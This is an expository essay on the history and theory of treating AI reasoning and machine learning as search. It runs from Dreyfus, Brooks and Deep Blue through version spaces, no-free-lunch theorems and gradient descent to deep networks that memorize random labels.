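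Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote a rebuttal in 1968, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He objected that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none exists. He also found only confusion in Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess. Dreyfus had argued that forced captures and blocked pieces keep the checkers tree small enough for a machine to enumerate, while chess needs the global awareness that machines lack. This made the limit depend on how many positions a machine could enumerate, a number that was growing as machines got faster.

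The 1976 lecture contains material for a more constructive reply. On this account, the player notices the undefended rook because it belongs to a stored pattern, and the pattern suggests what to try. Zeroing in is then generating good options, and counting out is testing them. This explains the order of events in the recording without assuming unconscious enumeration. It also concedes much to Dreyfus, since most of a master's skill now lies in something other than comparing options. The objection about the programmers' preparation was harder to answer. Newell and Simon themselves said that how a system constructs a suitable problem space was still a frontier research question.

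Later work on chess players addresses how much recognition contributes to their play. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), by Fernand Gobet and Simon, examined the play of a top grandmaster, Kasparov, against about half a dozen grandmasters at once. He had much less time per move than in a tournament, yet his rated strength was only slightly lower. Gobet and Simon inferred that recognition contributes more than look-ahead at this level. They relied on one exceptional player, who could still look ahead a little at each board. The psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst disputed the inference, using counts of grandmasters' errors in fast and slow games.

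Recognition and search may also be hard to separate. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* proposes that chunks grow into larger structures called templates, with slots that a player can quickly fill in for the position at hand. Templates help the player search, for instance by making it easier to keep track of an imagined position. They also let the player search through familiar types of position, not only moves.

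Dreyfus's question about how experts take in a whole situation also remained open. In *Expertise and Intuition*, Gobet and Philippe Chassy found problems with both his account and Simon's and proposed a third theory based on templates. Dreyfus, writing with his brother Stuart, came to see promise in neural networks. They pointed out that a trained network maps situations directly to actions, without anyone supplying rules drawn from a theory of the subject.

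### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, who ran a mobile robot group at MIT, attacked the symbol system hypothesis from an engineering standpoint in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He thought AI had gone wrong by separating reasoning from perception and movement. He was just as sceptical about heuristic search, which in his view relied on simple scoring formulas to keep the tree manageable. He noted that Samuel's learned scoring formula depended mostly on the piece count.

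Rodney Brooks's robots sensed the world often and used it as "its own best model", instead of building an internal model and planning over it. Each had layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors to motors. In the robot Allen, the lowest layer moved it away from obstacles, the next sent it in a random direction every ten seconds or so, and a third steered it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but the lower ones went on running.

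The robot Herbert wandered through offices and took empty soda cans from desks. Its behaviours sent each other no messages. A laser system drove the robot until its arm was in front of a can. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and started moving the arm when they stopped turning. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can in its hand, Herbert also grasped it and retracted its arm. Nothing in the robot represented the plan "find a can, reach, grasp, leave", though an observer would naturally describe its behaviour that way.

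The robot Herbert searched for cans by moving about. It did not generate possible courses of action and compare them before acting, so describing it as searching a space of plans would fit its behaviour but not its mechanism.

In *Situated Action* (1993), Alonso Vera and Simon argued that Brooks's robots were "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems". In their view, sonar readings become internal symbols, which the robot processes to select the symbols that drive its motors. They used the Tower of Hanoi to show that a symbol system can act without a stored plan. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Their program looks for the largest disk not yet on the goal peg and moves it there if the rules allow. Otherwise, its new goal is to move the largest disk in the way to the spare peg, and it repeats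 this process until some move is possible. After each move, it looks at the pegs again.

With three disks, this produces the shortest solution, which takes seven moves. The program keeps no list of goals, so an experimenter can rearrange the disks halfway through and it will carry on. It responds to its surroundings in the way Brooks wanted, and is plainly a symbol-processing program.

Vera and Simon's Tower of Hanoi example answers Brooks's attack on the 1976 hypothesis about symbols, but not his attack on the one about search. The program never considers a move that it doesn't make, so its branching factor is one, as in the algebra example.

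William Clancey, in *Situated Action*, a response with the same main title, also doubted the first defense. "We can model anything symbolically", he wrote, so showing that a symbolic description of a robot exists proves very little. He wanted to know what people can do that such programs cannot. His objection also applies to the search description, and is the same difficulty Newell and Simon had with the checkerboard.

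Vera and Simon were more persuasive in doubting that planless behaviour would extend to harder problems. A chimpanzee that has been carried to hidden food by a roundabout route will later go straight there, which seems to require something like a map. They also cited Navlab, a self-driving vehicle at Carnegie Mellon. Its developers had earlier built indoor robots similar to Brooks's, which failed badly outdoors. In one version of Navlab, a trained neural network kept the vehicle on the road, but it could not decide to turn left to reach a destination. A separate module with a map made those decisions.

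Brooks's own robot Toto supports the same conclusion. As it followed walls, Toto assigned a small processing unit to each landmark and linked the units of neighbouring places. When someone pressed a button for a destination, activation spread from the destination's unit, one link at a time, until it reached the robot's current location and set its direction. This does much the same job as breadth-first search run backwards from the goal, with many units working at once, although Brooks stressed that no central map or complete path existed. Herbert could manage without this because everything it needed was in front of its sensors, but Toto had to reach places it couldn't sense.

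Brooks admitted that his approach, like the older one, rested on hope. Nobody had shown how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together. He did not accept inability to play chess as an objection, because he thought it unfair to say that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying just because it can't play.

### Deep Blue

Newell and Simon doubted that computers would play good chess by brute-force search, which examines enormous numbers of positions with little selection. Some people still hoped that a fast enough computer could do it, and Newell and Simon granted that nothing in theory ruled this out. But large searches had produced only modest results, and Newell and Simon listed the poor prospects of this approach among "the important empirical findings" of chess research.

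The forecast soon looked doubtful. According to the Computer History Museum, Chess 4.5 became the first program to win a human tournament in 1976, the year the lecture appeared in print. Programs on faster machines then began to beat programs with more built-in chess knowledge. The museum explains that programs that discarded moves early sometimes discarded a brilliant one, a risk Shannon had acknowledged.

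The growth of the game tree was also less of an obstacle than it seemed. With well-ordered alpha-beta pruning, each extra turn of look-ahead multiplies the work by about six, so a computer 1,225 times faster can look four turns further ahead. That is a small gain in depth for so much speed, but hardware kept improving, and beating the best human player required only a limited depth.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, gives its speed as 200 million positions a second, compared with two a second for Kasparov. At three minutes a move, that is 36 billion positions for Deep Blue and 360 for Kasparov. Deep Blue could complete in five seconds the search that would have taken Shannon's machine more than 16 minutes.

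Deep Blue ran on a 30-node IBM supercomputer with 16 chess chips in each node. The Computer History Museum attributes its victory mainly to this hardware, since the software techniques were mostly twenty years old. This explanation leaves out much of the design effort. The chip's designers cared more about fitting the entire evaluation function onto one chip than about speed. They tried to include every evaluation term found in chess books, added terms to correct the known weaknesses of computer players, and left connections for extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared. The evaluation function was a much larger version of Shannon's formula of piece values and penalties, and people again decided what should count.

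Newell and Simon were therefore wrong about what brute force could achieve. They were partly right to expect that a program as good as the human experts would need very large stores of knowledge, since chess programs by then used book terms and databases of openings and endgames. Their view that the amount of search doesn't measure intelligence held up rather well in the match. Deep Blue examined a hundred million times as many positions as Kasparov and won by 3½ points to 2½, but its creators did not claim that it was intelligent, and said that if the building caught fire, Kasparov would run out and the machine would stay where it was.

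Dreyfus had been wrong about chess in a similar way, because counting out did reach championship level without zeroing in, though this did not affect his description of how people play. John McCarthy, who had once considered chess a central problem for AI, complained after Deep Blue's match that computer chess had produced no new theories of how to imitate human intelligence. People had designed most of Deep Blue's evaluation function by hand. About two decades later, programs that learned their own evaluation but still looked ahead overtook that approach. Later networks could choose strong moves without looking ahead.

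## Learning described as search, from 1977

Samuel described the training of his checkers program as a search for the highest point in a space of scoring formulas, but he was talking about one program. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Tom Mitchell turned the idea into a general account of learning from examples. *Version Spaces* (1977) presented a procedure that finds every rule consistent with a set of examples, and discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy. *An Analysis of Generalization as a Search Problem* (1979) classified the existing programs that generalized from examples by their search strategies, and compared what the strategies could do and how much computation they needed. Mitchell's best-known paper on the subject, *Generalization as Search*, appeared in 1982.

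Mitchell claims that, during training, a learning program searches its hypothesis space, the set of rules it could end up with, for one that fits its examples. This is literally true of his own method, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Version spaces

*Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, uses the example of predicting whether a man named Aldo will enjoy his favourite water sport on a given day. Six attributes describe a day. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and the air temperature, humidity, wind, water temperature and forecast have two possible values each, so there are 3 × 2⁵ = 96 possible days.

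For each of the six attributes, a rule either requires one value or accepts any value, so "sunny, with strong wind" is a rule but "sunny or cloudy" is not. Counting "any value", the sky has four options and each of the other attributes has three, which makes 972 rules. Adding the rule that Aldo never enjoys any day brings the total to 973.

The program sees four days. The last column counts the rules that still agree with every example so far.

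| Day | Sky | Air | Humidity | Wind | Water | Forecast | Enjoyed? | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sunny | Warm | Normal | Strong | Warm | Same | Yes | 64 |
| 2 | Sunny | Warm | High | Strong | Warm | Same | Yes | 32 |
| 3 | Rainy | Cold | High | Strong | Warm | Change | No | 28 |
| 4 | Sunny | Warm | High | Strong | Cool | Change | Yes | 6 |

Mitchell called the set of surviving rules the version space. A program could compute it by listing all 973 rules and crossing out the ones that fail. After day 1, a surviving rule must, for each attribute, either require the value seen that day or accept any value, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 rules. Day 2 was humid and day 1 was not, so no surviving rule can depend on humidity. Day 3 removes the four rules that would have accepted it. Day 4 removes every rule that depends on the water or the forecast.

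Listing every rule is impractical for larger spaces. Mitchell's candidate elimination algorithm finds the same six rules without a full list by using the fact that some rules are more general than others. For example, "sunny" accepts every day that "sunny, with strong wind" accepts, as well as sunny days without strong wind. The program stores only the most specific and the most general rules that fit the examples, since every rule between them also fits.

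1. The program starts with "no day" as its most specific rule and "every day" as its most general.
2. Aldo enjoyed day 1, so the specific rule has to accept it. It becomes an exact description of day 1.
3. He also enjoyed day 2, so the specific rule drops its requirement about humidity.
4. He did not enjoy day 3, which "every day" wrongly accepts. The program generates the smallest restrictions that would exclude it, of which there are seven: sunny, cloudy, warm air, normal humidity, light wind, cool water and an unchanged forecast. Four of them would also exclude day 1 or day 2, so it discards those and keeps sunny, warm air and unchanged forecast.
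5. He enjoyed day 4, when the water was cool and the forecast changed. The specific rule shrinks to "sunny, warm air, strong wind", and the program discards "unchanged forecast".

The six surviving rules are "sunny", "warm air", "sunny, warm air, strong wind" and the three possible pairs of those requirements. This is explicit search. In step 4 the program examines seven candidates, while the naive method examines 973.

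The program can now judge some new days with confidence. All six rules accept a sunny, warm, windy day with cool water, so the answer is yes. All six reject a cold, rainy day with light wind, so the answer is no. Three rules accept a sunny, warm day with light wind and three reject it. That makes it the best day to ask Aldo about, since either answer removes half of the rules. Three well-chosen questions are always enough to get from six rules to one. Judging a day involves no search, because the program only compares the day with the rules it has already found.

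The method relies on data without errors. If someone had recorded day 2 as a "no", the program would have immediately deleted the correct rule. Mitchell acknowledged that this limited the method's practical uses. *Generalizing Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1994) extended it to ambiguous and inconsistent data by computing separate version spaces and intersecting them.

The program can generalize only because its hypothesis space is restricted. The 96 days can be divided into "enjoyed" and "not enjoyed" in 2⁹⁶ ways, or about 8 × 10²⁸, and the program considers 973 of them. In *Concept Learning*, a set of lecture slides based on Mitchell's chapter, Riddle asks what would happen if it considered them all. After four examples, 2⁹² divisions would remain. Exactly half of them would put any given unseen day among the enjoyed days, so a vote would always end in a tie, and the program could classify only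 the days in its examples.

The same point applies to the two learners in an earlier section, which agreed on every training example and disagreed about everything else. Poole and Mackworth write in *Learning Issues* that what makes one hypothesis better than another is "something external to the data", and they call a tendency to prefer some hypotheses a bias. In the water sport example, the designer supplied the bias by choosing the six attributes and the form of the rules before the search began. Dreyfus had criticized the General Problem Solver on much the same grounds.

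### The textbook version

Textbooks applied the idea to the rest of AI. Each chapter of Thornton and du Boulay's *Artificial Intelligence Through Search* (1992) covers one technique, suggests how to understand it as a variant or generalization of search, and then implements it in two programming languages. The 1998 University of Washington slide *AI = Representation + Search* defines learning as "search through the space of possible functional approximations". It describes search as how to "construct (find)" the target function, and so treats building a function and finding one as the same thing, which critics of the search view would question.

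Poole and Mackworth state the view more carefully in their current edition, from 2023. Learning reduces to search "given a class of representations and a bias", so someone must first make the choices that allow generalization. The remaining steps are to define a search space, an evaluation function and a search method. Poole and Mackworth add that the spaces are usually too large to cover systematically, and that nearly all of machine learning's search techniques can be seen as local search, in which a program holds a current candidate and moves to a nearby one.

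Both procedures are called search, but local search gives a much weaker guarantee about its answer than Mitchell's candidate elimination. Candidate elimination accounts for every rule in its space, and the six that remain are all the rules consistent with the data. A local search usually returns one model out of many that fit equally well. Poole and Mackworth call the resulting preference a search bias, because the route the program took influences what it learned.

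### Montañez's definition

Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, replaced the loose analogy with a definition. A search problem has three parts:

- **The search space** is a finite set of candidates.
- **The target set** is a non-empty subset of the space, containing the candidates that count as solutions. The algorithm cannot see it.
- **The information resource** is a string of data that gives the algorithm something to start from and returns an evaluation of any candidate that the algorithm submits.

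In each round, the algorithm assigns every candidate a probability based on what it has learned so far, draws one at random according to those probabilities, submits it for evaluation and adds the result to its history. Each draw is called a query. Montañez gives the example of a city whose security team must decide which landmarks to guard against an attack. The landmarks are the search space, the places where the attackers are operating are the target, and the intelligence reports are the information resource. The reports may be good, useless or planted by the enemy.

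Vladimir Vapnik's general learning problem, the basis of statistical learning theory, fits this definition. A learner has a set of functions and a sample of data from an unknown source. It must find the function with the lowest expected loss over everything the source might produce, but it can measure only the average loss on the sample. Montañez makes the set of functions the search space, assuming it is finite, as it is for any model stored on a computer. The target set contains every function whose expected loss is within some small margin of the lowest possible. The sample is the information resource, and each function is evaluated by its average loss on it. The translation covers classification, the prediction of quantities and the estimation of probability distributions.

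### The Famine of Forte

Montañez proved that any one algorithm can do well on only a small share of the problems in this framework. Let p be the fraction of the space that lies in the target set, which is also the chance that a blind random query succeeds. Let q be the algorithm's chance of success per query, averaged over its queries. Then, among all problems with targets of a given size,

share of problems with q ≥ q_min ≤ p / q_min.

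Suppose ten of the million candidates in a space are targets, so that p = 0.00001. An algorithm can have a 50% chance of success per query on at most one problem in 50,000. If a 1% chance is good enough, the limit rises to one problem in 1,000.

The proof can be illustrated with ten boxes, one of which holds a prize. Suppose a program receives a hint and, because of it, opens box 3 half of the time and box 7 the other half. Its chance of success is 50% if the prize is in either of those boxes, which is two of the ten possible positions. The formula gives the same limit, 0.1 / 0.5 = 20%. No program can reach 50% for more than two boxes, even if there are ten billion, because the probabilities of opening each box add up to one. For larger targets, the algorithm's chance of success averages p over all possible target sets, so it can be q_min or higher for at most p / q_min of them. This holds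 for each hint separately, and therefore for all of them together.

The bound counts every pairing of a target with an information resource, including those in which the information is irrelevant or misleading. Montañez points out that his result therefore doesn't depend on how common different problems are in the real world. This is right, but the bound doesn't measure how often people meet favourable problems. A large language model that translates, writes code and proves theorems doesn't violate the bound, because the tasks people give it are a vanishingly small fraction of the problems in Montañez's set and have a great deal in common.

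Another of his theorems is more useful here, because it takes account of how informative the data are:

q ≤ (I + D + 1) / B.

I is the number of bits the information resource provides about the target. D measures how predictable the target was beforehand, and is zero if all targets were equally likely. The 1 allows for luck. B, which equals log₂(1/p), is the number of bits needed to locate a target blind.

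Montañez applies this to a learner that has to give yes-or-no answers to 100 unseen cases. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and if up to ten mistakes are acceptable, about 1.9 × 10¹³ of them count as solutions. B is then about 56 bits by the paper's formula, although the paper gives 59. If all targets were equally likely beforehand and the training data provide 27 bits of information about the right answers, the learner's chance of success is at most 28/56, or 50%. The data can provide those bits only if the seen and unseen cases are related, and the theorem does not establish that they are.

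### No free lunch

These results derive from the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert published one for learning from labelled examples in 1996 and then, with William Macready, one for search. According to both, all algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem is weighted equally.

A small example shows why this holds for search. Each of three boxes is either full or empty, which gives eight arrangements, and a program may open two boxes. The first box it opens is full in four of the eight arrangements, and the second is full in two of the remaining four. The program therefore finds a full box in six of the eight arrangements, whatever order it uses. Choosing the second box based on what was in the first doesn't help, because the contents of one box give no information about the others.

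For learning, the theorem describes the same situation as Riddle's tied vote. If every way of dividing the 96 days is equally likely, four labelled days carry no information about the other 92, and all learners do equally well on them on average. The theorem concerns only cases outside the training data. A learner can get the training examples right by remembering them.

Scientists commonly choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means fitting each method to part of the data, scoring it on the rest and keeping the best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that a scientist who kept the worst method instead would do equally well, averaged over all possible problems. Hardly anyone would do that, so in practice everyone assumes something about which problems occur in the world. Wolpert observes that nobody has managed to formalize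 that assumption.

He insists that the equal weighting is a mathematical tool and that the theorems give no reason to think it describes the world. They show that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on. Showing that real problems are not equally likely doesn't by itself favour any algorithm. Someone still has to say which problems are likelier and why the algorithm suits them.

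The no-free-lunch theorems concern average performance, so they allow an algorithm to do superbly on most problems if it fails terribly on a few. Montañez's bound in The Famine of Forte rules this out when targets are rare. An algorithm can then do superbly on only a small share of problems, however badly it does on the others.

In *Decomposable Probability-of-Success Metrics in Algorithmic Search*, Sam, Williams and colleagues (2020) proved a no-free-lunch theorem within Montañez's framework, which covers both search and learning. They also extended the famine bound to other measures of success, including one that counts only the last query. That measure suits learning better than an average over queries, because users receive only the final model.

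### The missing goal test

Dijkstra's algorithm, from the first section, checks whether each junction it reaches is the station, and stops when it is. Newell and Simon included a test of this kind in their definition of a problem. A learning program has no such test for whether its result is what its users want.

The road-distance example, in which a program multiplied straight-line distance by a number *w* fitted to two measured trips, shows the consequences. Suppose people in the region make only four trips, all equally often, and two of them are the measured ones. Of the two unmeasured trips, one is 3 km in a straight line and 4.5 km by road, and the other is 5 km in a straight line and 7.5 km by road. The program chooses *w* from seven values.

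| *w* | Average squared error, two measured trips | Average squared error, all four trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.63 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 1.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| 1.3 | **0.10** | 0.39 |
| 1.4 | 0.20 | **0.19** |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1.6 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

In Montañez's terms, the search space is the seven values and the information resource is the middle column. If the margin is 0.1, the target set is 1.4 and 1.5, the values whose error over all four trips is within 0.1 of the lowest. Even if the program tries every candidate, it will settle on 1.3 and miss the target. A value picked at random would be in the target set two times in seven.

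In the route example, a program found a shorter route by searching longer. Here the program has nothing left to search, so it needs a third trip.

Montañez's definition accounts for this, since the target is hidden and the algorithm gets information about it only through the information resource. In his outline of the general algorithm, the program makes its queries and stops when they run out. A separate final step, in which the algorithm has no part, then checks whether any of them hit the target. The route planners in the earlier sections can test whether they have reached a solution, whereas Montañez's algorithm may find one but has no way to identify it.

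A test set, examples held back from training, helps only partly. In Montañez's example with 100 cases, a solution is a set of answers with at most ten errors on held-back data. In his translation of Vapnik's problem, it is a function with low expected loss on everything the source might produce. A developer can count errors on held-back data but can only estimate expected loss. Poole and Mackworth call a test set an approximation, since the real measure is performance on future tasks, and they warn against using the test cases in training at all. A developer who keeps adjusting a program until its test score improves makes the test set part of the information resource and loses the independent check.

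Mitchell's program can detect that it has finished only when its most specific and most general rules become identical, which means that only one rule fits the data. It can then stop, provided that the examples contain no errors and the correct rule is among the 973. The program cannot fully check either condition. If no rule survives, at least one condition has failed, but a single surviving rule does not prove that both hold.

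Chess programs also use a substitute for the real goal, such as Shannon's scoring formula. That substitute gets corrected because games end with a clear result. But corrections to a learning program arrive one case at a time, after people have begun to rely on it.

Someone who holds that learning is search can answer that the goal is to find a hypothesis that fits the training examples, which a program can test. However, the two learners that disagreed about every new case would both pass this test, and so would all six of the surviving rules about Aldo. Mitchell explicitly assumes that a rule that fits a large enough set of examples will also fit cases the learner hasn't seen. He calls this assumption the inductive learning hypothesis. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no search procedure can make it unnecessary.

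### The charge of emptiness

If learning, route finding, chess and sorting are all search, perhaps calling something search is no longer informative. The philosopher Philip Kitcher discussed this general problem in 1981. He held that scientists explain the world by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument, so he needed to exclude patterns that could account for anything. One example is the argument that God wants something to happen, whatever God wants happens, and therefore it happens. Kitcher regarded such unification as spurious because any statement can fill the gap in the pattern, whereas an explanatory pattern must restrict what can go into it.

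Describing a process as search places few restrictions on it. The description requires only a set that contains the outcome and a goal that the outcome meets, so even a river's course to the sea fits. The course notes *Searching State Space* give sorting as a case where search is unnecessary, yet list it under the heading "Fully informed search".

Montañez's framework has the same difficulty in a precise form. When he applies it to classification, the learner makes one query, outputting its final hypothesis. All of training, whether the program compared a million hypotheses or none, goes into computing the probabilities for that draw. By this definition, a program that ignores its data and always returns the same answer is also a searcher. He also proves that any algorithm's average chance of success equals that of a single random draw from a suitable distribution. His theorems therefore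 hold for every procedure that ends by picking a member of a set, and cannot be used to distinguish explicit search from the others.

One reply is that the search description shows a problem all these fields share. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the size of the task, as the lines of play in chess do with each extra turn. Adding a seventh attribute with two values to the description of Aldo's days would raise the number of days from 96 to 192, the number of rules from 973 to 2,917, and the number of ways to divide the days from 2⁹⁶ to 2¹⁹². Faster computers don't help much against such growth, so any method that works must avoid examining most candidates. We can therefore ask what structure allows each method to skip them. Candidate elimination uses the ordering of rules from specific to general, alpha-beta pruning uses the opponent's freedom to choose the reply, and neural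 networks use the slope of the loss, which a later section takes up.

This reply is correct but incomplete. Problems that share an obstacle may need different ways around it, and learning also faces another obstacle. Even if a computer could examine all 2⁹⁶ divisions of the days, the divisions that fit the days it had seen would split evenly on every day it had not seen.

A stronger reply is that the description leads to theorems, including one about sorting. Each comparison of two names has two outcomes, so 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2²¹ = 2,097,152 orders, too few for the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten names. Therefore no program that sorts by comparing names can guarantee to sort ten of them in fewer than 22 comparisons. Merge sort may need 25, which is close to this limit. The same argument gives three questions for six rules about Aldo. It treats sorting as narrowing down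 a set of candidates, even though no sorting program lists them. An account of how merge sort combines its lists would not reveal the limit. We can learn something about sorting from the description, though not how any particular program sorts.

Describing learning as search has also suggested new methods. Wolpert describes a "dictionary" between learning from examples and a family of search algorithms that, at each step, choose a probability distribution and draw the next candidate from it. Choosing that distribution from the candidates evaluated so far is formally the same problem as choosing a hypothesis from training data, so researchers can translate techniques between the two. Simulated annealing, for example, is a search method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate, and its temperature setting controls how readily it does so. The dictionary turns cross-validation into a way of adjusting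 the temperature using only candidates the program has already evaluated. In experiments, this and similar translations improved search algorithms that were already strong.

Wolpert's dictionary supports the claim that search and learning are closely related. It gives less support to the claim that learning is a kind of search, because the designers in these experiments improved their search programs by treating a step of the search as a learning problem. The dictionary translates in both directions, so it doesn't show that either search or learning is more basic.

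The version of the view that best meets Kitcher's demand is also one of the narrowest. De Raedt and Bruynooghe built on Mitchell's 1982 paper to write Gencol, a generic learning algorithm whose search strategy and rule language are settings. By choosing these settings, they reproduced four systems that had looked quite different: a family of programs that learn decision trees, Shapiro's Model Inference System, Michalski's AQ method and Mitchell's candidate elimination. They conjectured that Gencol covers most concept learners that work by making rules more general or more specific. They said it does not cover genetic learning or simulated annealing.

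A critic could refute that conjecture by finding an ordinary concept learner of the right type that no choice of settings reproduces. The conjecture's scope is limited, though, because changing one weight in a neural network typically makes it accept some cases it used to reject and reject others it used to accept. The new network is then neither more general nor more specific than the old one, so the ordering that made Mitchell's search efficient does not show which way to move the weights.

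## Deep learning as function fitting, from 2012

The slope of the loss shows which way to move the weights. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, an efficient way of computing that slope, and most neural networks since then have learned by following it downhill. The breakthrough came in 2012, when Hinton's group in Toronto trained AlexNet, a network with many layers, on more than a million labelled photographs. AlexNet sorted new photographs into a thousand categories with far fewer mistakes than any rival. Training many-layered networks became known as deep learning, and it soon became the main approach to speech recognition and translation as well.

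Critics call this function fitting and say it is fundamentally different from search. They may mean the training or the finished network, and their case is much stronger for the finished network.

### One weight, three methods

Suppose a program has to fit the line y = wx to two points, (1, 2) and (2, 3). As in the road-distance example, the loss is the average squared error:

L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 3)²].

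A formula gives the best *w* directly. The program multiplies each x by its y and adds the products, which gives 2 + 6 = 8. It then divides by the sum of the squared x values, 1 + 4 = 5, and returns 1.6.

Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss, which here is 5w − 8. Starting at zero with a step size of 0.1, it goes through these values.

| Step | *w* | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.5 | −8 |
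| 1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | −4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.125 | −0.5 |

The distance to 1.6 halves at every step, so the program gets as close as anyone likes without ever quite arriving.

The third method uses a grid. The program computes the loss at 201 values of *w*, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.01, and returns the value with the lowest loss, 1.60. It finds the minimum exactly only because 1.60 is on the grid.

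The grid method is clearly explicit search, but the formula isn't, because the only value of *w* it produces is the answer. Gradient descent falls in between. As described in the first section, it uses each value to choose the next, like an explicit search, but never compares candidate values. With a step size of 0.2, it is equivalent to the formula, reaching 1.6 in a single step from any starting point, because w − 0.2(5w − 8) equals 1.6 whatever *w* is. The step size therefore determines whether the same code calculates the answer directly or approaches it gradually.

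Plain gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss, not its value. With a step size of 0.5 it goes from 0 to 4, then −2, then 7, while the loss climbs from 6.5 to 73, and nothing in the procedure stops it. In practice a developer watches the loss, tries several step sizes and keeps the one that works best, which is an explicit search with gradient descent running inside it.

With one weight, whether gradient descent counts as search depends mostly on what "search" means. The question is more substantive for networks with millions of weights, where the methods need vastly different amounts of computation and may end up with different functions.

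### The cost of a step

Backpropagation computes the slope for every weight in one sweep from the output back to the input. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a weight *a*, then multiply the result by a weight *b*. The input is 1, the correct output is 3, and the weights are currently *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The intermediate value is 2, the output is 2, and the squared error is 1.

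1. The output is 1 too low, so the slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (−1) = −2.
2. The output changes by 2 (the intermediate value) for each unit of change in *b*, so the slope for *b* is −2 × 2 = −4.
3. The output changes by *b*, which is 1, for each unit of change in the intermediate value, so the slope there is −2 × 1 = −2.
4. The intermediate value changes by the input, 1, for each unit of change in *a*, so the slope for *a* is also −2.

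Each layer reuses the slope computed for the layer after it, so one backward sweep takes about as much computation as a few forward passes, however many weights there are. Changing each weight slightly in turn and rerunning the network would take a forward pass for every weight.

| Weights | Settings on a grid with 201 values per weight | Slopes per gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 1 |
| 2 | 40,401 | 2 |
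| 10 | about 10²³ | 10 |
| 1.65 million | about 10 to the power 3.8 million | 1.65 million |

The best argument for counting training as search is that gradient descent moves through a space of weight settings, using slopes to skip nearly all of them. The slopes give the same kind of guidance as the click in the bicycle-lock example, but for every weight at once. The computation needed for each step grows with the number of weights, not the number of possible combinations. *Loss landscapes and understanding deep learning* (2023), a blog post, says that neural networks can "convert an exponential problem into a polynomial one", but that this makes the result somewhat harder for people to understand.

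A critic can answer that restricting the settings to a grid changes the nature of the job. On a grid, each setting is a separate item, and testing one gives no information about the others. A slope exists only because the loss varies smoothly between settings. There is nothing halfway between two chess moves, so a chess program has no slope to follow and has to try the moves. For the same reason, GenMRP, the navigation system described earlier, uses a workaround to train a network through Dijkstra's algorithm.

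Gradient descent also lacks the guarantee that A* and the grid provide. In the network with weights *a* and *b*, both slopes are zero when both weights are zero, so gradient descent started there never moves. The loss there is 9, and almost any small change that gives the two weights the same sign would lower it. Such a point, flat but with the loss falling in some directions, is called a saddle. According to the 2023 blog post, nearly all the flat points in large networks seem to be saddles rather than dead ends, which would help to explain why training works. Nobody has proved this for networks in general. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training even a network of three units is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in every case.

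In the little network, any two weights whose product is 3 fit the example perfectly, such as 1 and 3, 2 and 1.5, or −1 and −3. All these pairs compute the same function. In a large network, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly but give different outputs for new cases.

### Networks that memorize random labels

Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville argue in their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) that learning differs from pure optimization. In pure optimization, the only aim is a low value of the function, whereas developers lower the training loss in the hope that the program will do well on cases it has not seen. Doing well on those cases is the goal test that the previous section described as missing. Developers therefore often stop training when the score on held-back examples stops improving, even if the training loss is still falling steeply.

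An experiment from the same year showed how much the two aims can differ. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one, so a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". They then trained ordinary image networks on it without changing the training settings.

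| Network | Weights | Labels | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | random | 100% | 10.48% |

Random labels are unrelated to the images, so no method can do better on new images than guessing, which is right 10% of the time with ten categories. The networks still memorized the labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the correct ones. They could also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, the collection behind AlexNet's success, a larger network matched 95.20% of about a million random labels from a thousand categories.

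Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples, where d is the number of values in each input. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 103,072 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

The usual explanation of generalization had been that a good learner has a restricted hypothesis space, like the 973 rules of Mitchell's program. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label results rule out the simple version of this explanation. If networks could express only simple functions, they would have failed to fit the random labels. A hypothesis space that contains every labelling leads to the tied vote about Aldo's unseen days. Yet the small Inception network classified 85.75% of new images correctly after training on the true labels.

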